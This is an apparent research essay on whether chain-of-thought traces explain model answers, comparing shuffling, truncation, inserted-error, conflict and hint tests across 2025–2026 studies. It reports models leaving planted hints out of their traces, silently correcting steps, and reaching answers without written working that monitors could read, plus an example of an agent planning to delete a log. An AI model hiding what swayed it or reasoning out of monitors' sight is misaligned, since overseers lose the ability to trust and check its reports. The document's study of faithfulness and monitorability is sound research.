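A better score would also distinguish sensitivity to logical order from sensitivity to any change in order. The experimenter could compare reorderings that respect the dependency graph with equally large reorderings that break it. In the number-base argument, moving D to the front should not affect a reader that follows the logic, but moving E ahead of C should. If both moves lower the answer's probability equally, the score is measuring sensitivity to any change in order.

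To test reliance after training, the experimenter could change "b + 7 divides 56" to "b + 7 divides 48", remove the later lines, and let the trained model finish. A model that relies on its steps should answer 58 instead of 70. If CRoS training increases reliance, a model trained with it should answer 58 more often than a model trained only for correctness.

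## What shuffling results say about chain-of-thought as an explanation

If a model gives the same answer after someone shuffles the steps of its trace, it is tempting to conclude that the trace never explained the answer. The argument has three premises:

1. A trace explains an answer by reasoning only if its later steps rest on its earlier ones, and the answer rests on those steps in turn.
2. If the answer rested on the steps in this way, putting them out of order would change it.
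3. Putting the steps out of order seldom changes the answer.

The sceptic concludes that the trace doesn't explain the answer, but premise 2 is false and the argument uses "the answer" to mean two different things. Premise 1 fairly describes what people mean when they offer a chain of reasoning as an explanation. Premise 3 is roughly true for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, though not for OLMo on programming problems.

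### Support and position

Premise 1 is about which steps support which, while premise 2 is about the order they appear in. In the number-base argument, E follows from C and D wherever those lines appear. Premise 2 therefore holds for a chain-following reader but not for a structure-recovering one. To show that support doesn't matter, the sceptic would have to change what the steps say, rather than their order, and find that the answer stays the same.

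A shuffling experiment involves two separate runs. In the first, a model writes a trace and gives the answer we want to explain. In the second, a reader gets a shuffled copy of the trace and gives another answer. Suppose a mathematician writes each line of a proof on a card as she finds it, then drops the cards. A colleague who picks them up in a random order may still see why the theorem holds, or may just read the card that states it. In either case, the cards can still contain the proof she found.

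Suppose a model wrote the six-step argument and then gave its answer. Shuffling the finished trace changes only the input the model uses to produce the answer. If the answer stays the same, that suggests the model didn't need the steps in their original order to produce it. This result doesn't show whether the model used C and D when it wrote E.

The fact that the model wrote the lines in order also doesn't show that it used them to get the answer, since it could have reached 70 before the first line and produced a derivation to fit. To find out whether it did, researchers have to study the model while it writes.

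### Evidence from the writing stage

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, recorded a model's internal state at the end of each sentence of its trace and compressed each state to a short list of numbers, z. They then fitted a model in which the reasoning moves between a few hidden regimes, each with its own rule for the next state:

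zₜ₊₁ = A_s zₜ + b_s + noise, where s is the current regime.

They compared its predictions with those of a single linear rule, first with the states in their true order and then with the states shuffled. The figures below give the gain in R², the share of variation that a model predicts, on grade-school problems:

| Gain over a single rule | Base model: true order | Base model: shuffled | Reasoning model: true order | Reasoning model: shuffled |
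|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | +0.062 | −0.437 | +0.049 | −0.250 |
| Qwen-14B | +0.075 | −0.341 | +0.061 | −0.349 |
| Llama-8B | +0.088 | −0.165 | +0.039 | −0.166 |

Shuffling turned every gain into a loss, and did the same on MATH-500. The order of the model's states as it writes therefore helps to predict what comes next. Experiments in which a model reads a shuffled trace can't reveal this.

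However, this result doesn't show that the models follow an argument. Each state reflects all the text so far, so neighbouring states will be similar in almost any continuous text. A recipe, for example, might give a similar result. The base models had larger predictive gains than the reasoning models in all six comparisons on these two tests, so the gain isn't a sign of better reasoning. Harrasse and colleagues shuffled recorded states, not text, so no model had to continue from a disordered trace. Comparing valid reorderings with invalid ones would be a more specific control, both here and for the CRoS score.

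Changing a step during writing is a more direct test. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its trace, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. If later steps rest on earlier ones, the error should carry through to the answer. The tests were GSM8K, the multiple-choice test MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks:

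| Continuations ending in a wrong answer (%) | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama followed the altered step more often on tests that were harder for them. The type of error doesn't explain this pattern. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in both tests, Gemma's error rate was 3.9% on GSM8K and 64.5% on a multistep arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard. Some of the automatic labels are unreliable. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, they showed errors carried through in 44% of cases, while human annotators found this in only 24%. But the arithmetic task has whole-number answers, which are easy to score.

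On hard arithmetic, what Gemma writes next often depends on what it has just written. The low rate on GSM8K is harder to interpret. Jia and Mu call traces "decorative" on easy tasks because the model reaches the right answer despite the altered step, but a model can rely on its written steps and still catch a mistake in one of them. It still has the question and the earlier correct steps, and it can redo the calculation. In one of Jia and Mu's examples, the model writes that the problem gives a different number.

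A small artificial task shows how two models could write the same trace and use it differently. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, with chains such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

A model that uses the middle step calculates 18 − 19 modulo 97, while one that skips it works out the answer from the first expression, and both answer 96. If an experimenter changes 18 to 20, the first model answers 1 and the second still answers 96. Models learned to use the middle step when the training data had little noise, and to skip it when errors in that step were common enough, which makes sense because the original expression was then more reliable. Shuffling can't distinguish the two models here because there is only one intermediate step to move.

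For longer traces, Liu and colleagues compare how well a model predicts a step from all the earlier steps with how well it does from the supporting steps alone. They count any improvement from the other steps as unfaithful dependence. For the answer, more of this dependence consistently went with greater uncertainty, but it was only weakly linked to correctness. The measure is strict, as the number-base example shows when its graph is drawn by their rule. D has no parents in that graph, so if A makes D easier to predict just by introducing the expression b + 7, that counts as unfaithful.

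None of these measures establishes whether an ordinary AIME trace records how a model found its answer. An experimenter could gather better evidence by altering steps while a model writes its trace and also shuffling the same model's finished traces. If altered steps led to wrong answers but shuffling did no harm, the model would depend on its steps while writing a trace but would not need them in order when reading a finished one.

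### A right answer is not a checked argument

The sceptic is partly right. A reader that answers 70 from the order E, B, F, D, A, C may have copied the third line, so its answer is no evidence that it checked whether 70 follows. The same is true of a correct answer from an intact trace, which is just as easy to copy.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) measured how much of a trace a model needs to answer factual questions from several paragraphs. With only the final line of the trace, two Qwen3 models came within 2 percentage points of their accuracy with the whole trace. Replacing the right answer in traces with the title of an irrelevant paragraph turned 39.9–63.6% of previously correct answers into wrong ones across four Qwen3 models, although the paragraphs containing the right answer were still in the input. A model that checked the trace's conclusion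 against those paragraphs would have caught many of these substitutions.

Models that write their own traces can also reach the right answer through invalid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* tested this with synthetic word problems in which a program can check every step. The program can reject a step that uses the wrong quantity even if the arithmetic is right.

The model had 124 million parameters and was trained only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid traces. At 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). Nearly half of those 750 traces didn't parse, so a reader could have seen that something was wrong. The other 384, or 16% of all correct answers at this level, are more worrying because they looked well formed and their arithmetic was correct, but they didn't fit the problem.

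Some of these are near misses. For example, if two quantities both equal 21, a step can use the wrong one and still get the right number. Luck also explains some correct answers, because all the arithmetic is modulo 23 and a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. In either case the trace is not a valid derivation, so a correct answer is not enough to infer that the trace is valid.

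*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also trained models on traces whose opening sentences had their tokens in random order:

| Accuracy (%) | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid traces | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| No trace | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models learned to write a scrambled block followed by normal sentences, so none of their traces passed the checker. With 10% of the sentences scrambled (21% of the tokens, because the cut fell at sentence ends), the models were as accurate as those trained on valid traces. Either the scrambled text partly served the purpose of the missing steps, or the model made up for those steps without using text. In either case, the trace helped the model but would not convince a reader who tried to follow it.

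### What other tests can detect

Shuffling changes the order of the steps in a trace but keeps all the content. Other tests remove content, add false content, or plant an influence and check whether it appears in the trace. The tests can lead to different conclusions about the same trace because they measure different things.

Truncation shows when an answer becomes likely. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a trace after each token and forced the model to answer. If pₖ is the probability of its eventual answer after k tokens, and p_T the probability after the whole trace, their measure of causal importance is

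CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if they are the same. Suppose the answer 70 has a probability of 0.1 for the first half of a trace and 0.9 from then on. Using natural logarithms, the divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.37, so CIR is about 0.18. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is zero.

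A low CIR score doesn't always mean that the model had decided on its answer in advance. If the model finishes the derivation in the first tenth of the trace and spends the rest checking it, CIR is only about 0.04, even though the first tenth was essential. Nor does a high score show that the model followed the argument, because a model that has no answer until it copies the final line would also score highly. GPT-OSS-120B would probably get a high score, since it relies on its traces for AIME problems, but shuffling their lines does little harm.

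Yu and colleagues also measure sufficiency. They delete the answer from the trace and ask another model to work it out, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if the two results agree. They acknowledge that this test is lenient, since a trace can pass with steps missing. It probably wouldn't detect a shuffle either, because the second model may still be able to work out the answer from shuffled steps.

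They used both measures to study Qwen2.5-3B as it trained on 40 puzzle tasks with rewards for correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning gave similar accuracy, which suggests those traces weren't needed. A little training on good traces beforehand raised both measures, and so did rewarding the measures directly, without loss of accuracy. Neither measure requires the trace to be fragile when shuffled, whereas the CRoS reward does.

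Deleting a trace shows whether it helps, but not whether the model would follow it when other information contradicts it. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the passage after a model had written its trace. In one example, the model reads a passage edited to give a false birthplace for the entertainer Jimmy Fallon and writes a trace that reaches the false conclusion. The experimenter then supplies the original passage with the old trace. The model either continues the trace as if it were its own thinking, or receives a new request that contains the trace followed by the passage.

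For gpt-oss-20b on the HotpotQA test, when the trace and passage agreed, removing the trace lowered accuracy by 4.7 points whether the model was continuing its own thinking or answering a new request. A deletion test would therefore have found no difference between the two arrangements. But when the trace and passage disagreed, the model followed the passage 24.0% of the time when continuing its own thinking and 78.0% of the time in a new request. For two of the three models tested both ways, most of the gap between arrangements came from whether the trace or the passage came last. A model's answers can therefore depend heavily on where the trace is placed, even if they don't depend on the order of lines within it.

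Hint tests, like the one in *CRoS*, look for influences that a trace leaves out. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the hint is a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". When the model switches its answer to C, a judge model checks whether the trace mentions the hint. A careful test also repeats the question without the hint, to account for ordinary variation between runs.

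| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | A reader's need for the original order | Whether steps depended on each other during writing |
| Truncation | When the answer becomes likely | Whether the model follows the argument or copies its conclusion |
| Inserted error | Later text that depends on the altered step | Reliance on steps that the model can recalculate |
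| Conflict with evidence | Deference to the trace over other information | How the model produced the trace |
| Hint | A planted influence that the trace omits | Influences nobody planted, and whether the written steps mattered |

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

The wider dispute over chain-of-thought as an explanation is mostly about hints and omissions, and has little to do with order. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for a faithful explanation: its steps must be sound, the conclusion must causally depend on them, and they must disclose all the relevant causes. They found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret a model, and they argue that this trust is misplaced.

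In some experiments, the right option in a prompt's examples was always in the same position. Models picked up the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the traces never mentioned it. When prompts contained a suggested answer that changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) also reports that models systematically underreport hints, across more than 9,000 test cases.

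Barez and colleagues also describe silent corrections. In one example, a trace gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 but later uses the correct length, 13, without comment. Someone who followed the written steps would get a different perimeter, so the model must have done something that the trace leaves out.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over many layers and tokens, so any short account in words must leave most of it out. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other tests.

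Suppose a hint suggests 84 for the number-base problem, and the model then fails to subtract 7 from each value of b + 7. The trace contains the faulty sum, and the answer depends on it. Someone reading the trace can see how the model got 84 but not why it made that mistake. The trace therefore fails the hint test, even though its steps produced the answer.

But an omission can still matter. If a model recommends a loan because of an applicant's name and writes only about income, the trace omits the reason for the recommendation. Barez and colleagues ask only for the causes relevant to the conclusion, not a record of every internal operation. The influences that hint tests show to be missing are the ones someone needs to know about to understand what swayed the model.

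Zaman and Srivastava also report that models mention hints much more often with larger budgets, as measured by faithful@k. If this measure counts a success when any of k traces mentions the hint, as the name suggests, part of the increase comes simply from sampling more traces. A model that mentions a hint in 25% of its traces would have a 94% chance of mentioning it at least once in ten independent traces. Such a success shows that the model can report the hint's influence, but a user normally sees only one trace.

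Shuffling results support the sceptical view of chain-of-thought less than they seem to. A trace can meet all three conditions even if a reader doesn't need its steps in the original order. The condition on causal dependence comes closest to requiring that order, because Barez and colleagues treat a statement as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. But this rule has the same weakness as step necessity. If a trace repeats a statement that the answer depends on, the rule could make every copy count as irrelevant. Hidden influences and silent corrections remain the best evidence that traces are poor explanations.

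### Reading, judging and auditing

A reader can use a trace to check an answer without knowing whether the trace is faithful. If every step follows and the premises match the question, the argument supports the answer, however the model found it. The reader has to check the steps against each other and, as the manatee problems show, against the question.

To find out why a model gave an answer, it helps to change the suspected cause and ask again, for instance by removing a suggested answer or an applicant's name from the prompt. Checking the logic of the trace can't show why the model answered as it did. If the answer changes and the trace didn't mention what was removed, the trace left out something important.

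An automated judge needs testing before anyone relies on it, because it could do well without checking logic, as a confidence-based scorer could. The developer can break a step in the middle of a trace, leave the final answer correct, and see whether the judge flags the broken step. Telling the judge to be careful may not be enough. In the conflicts that Li and colleagues created, an instruction to verify the trace left most of the answers uncorrected, but letting the model reason again corrected most of them. A judge should probably also receive the trace as material to examine rather than as its own earlier thinking, with the evidence placed after the trace.

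An auditor looking for misconduct applies yet another standard, monitorability. The UK government's AI Security Institute defines this in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A trace can meet this standard without being a full explanation. If an agent writes that it plans to delete a log, the auditor can act on that sentence wherever it appears in the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for monitoring traces on these grounds, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

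A clean trace is much weaker evidence, especially if the model could have done the task without writing anything. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that models can increasingly do this. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among the models tested was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that the ability to solve problems without written working improves as base models get better at predicting text, so it will probably keep growing.

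An auditor therefore has to find out, for each kind of task, whether the model needs its trace. The answer also affects future shuffling experiments. AIME contestants get an average of 12 minutes per problem, and the forced readers in Chen and colleagues' study could solve almost none of the problems without a trace. A model like GPT-6 Astra could probably solve many without one. Shuffling the trace would then not lower its accuracy much even if it ignored the trace completely, so an experimenter would need harder problems to learn how it reads a trace.
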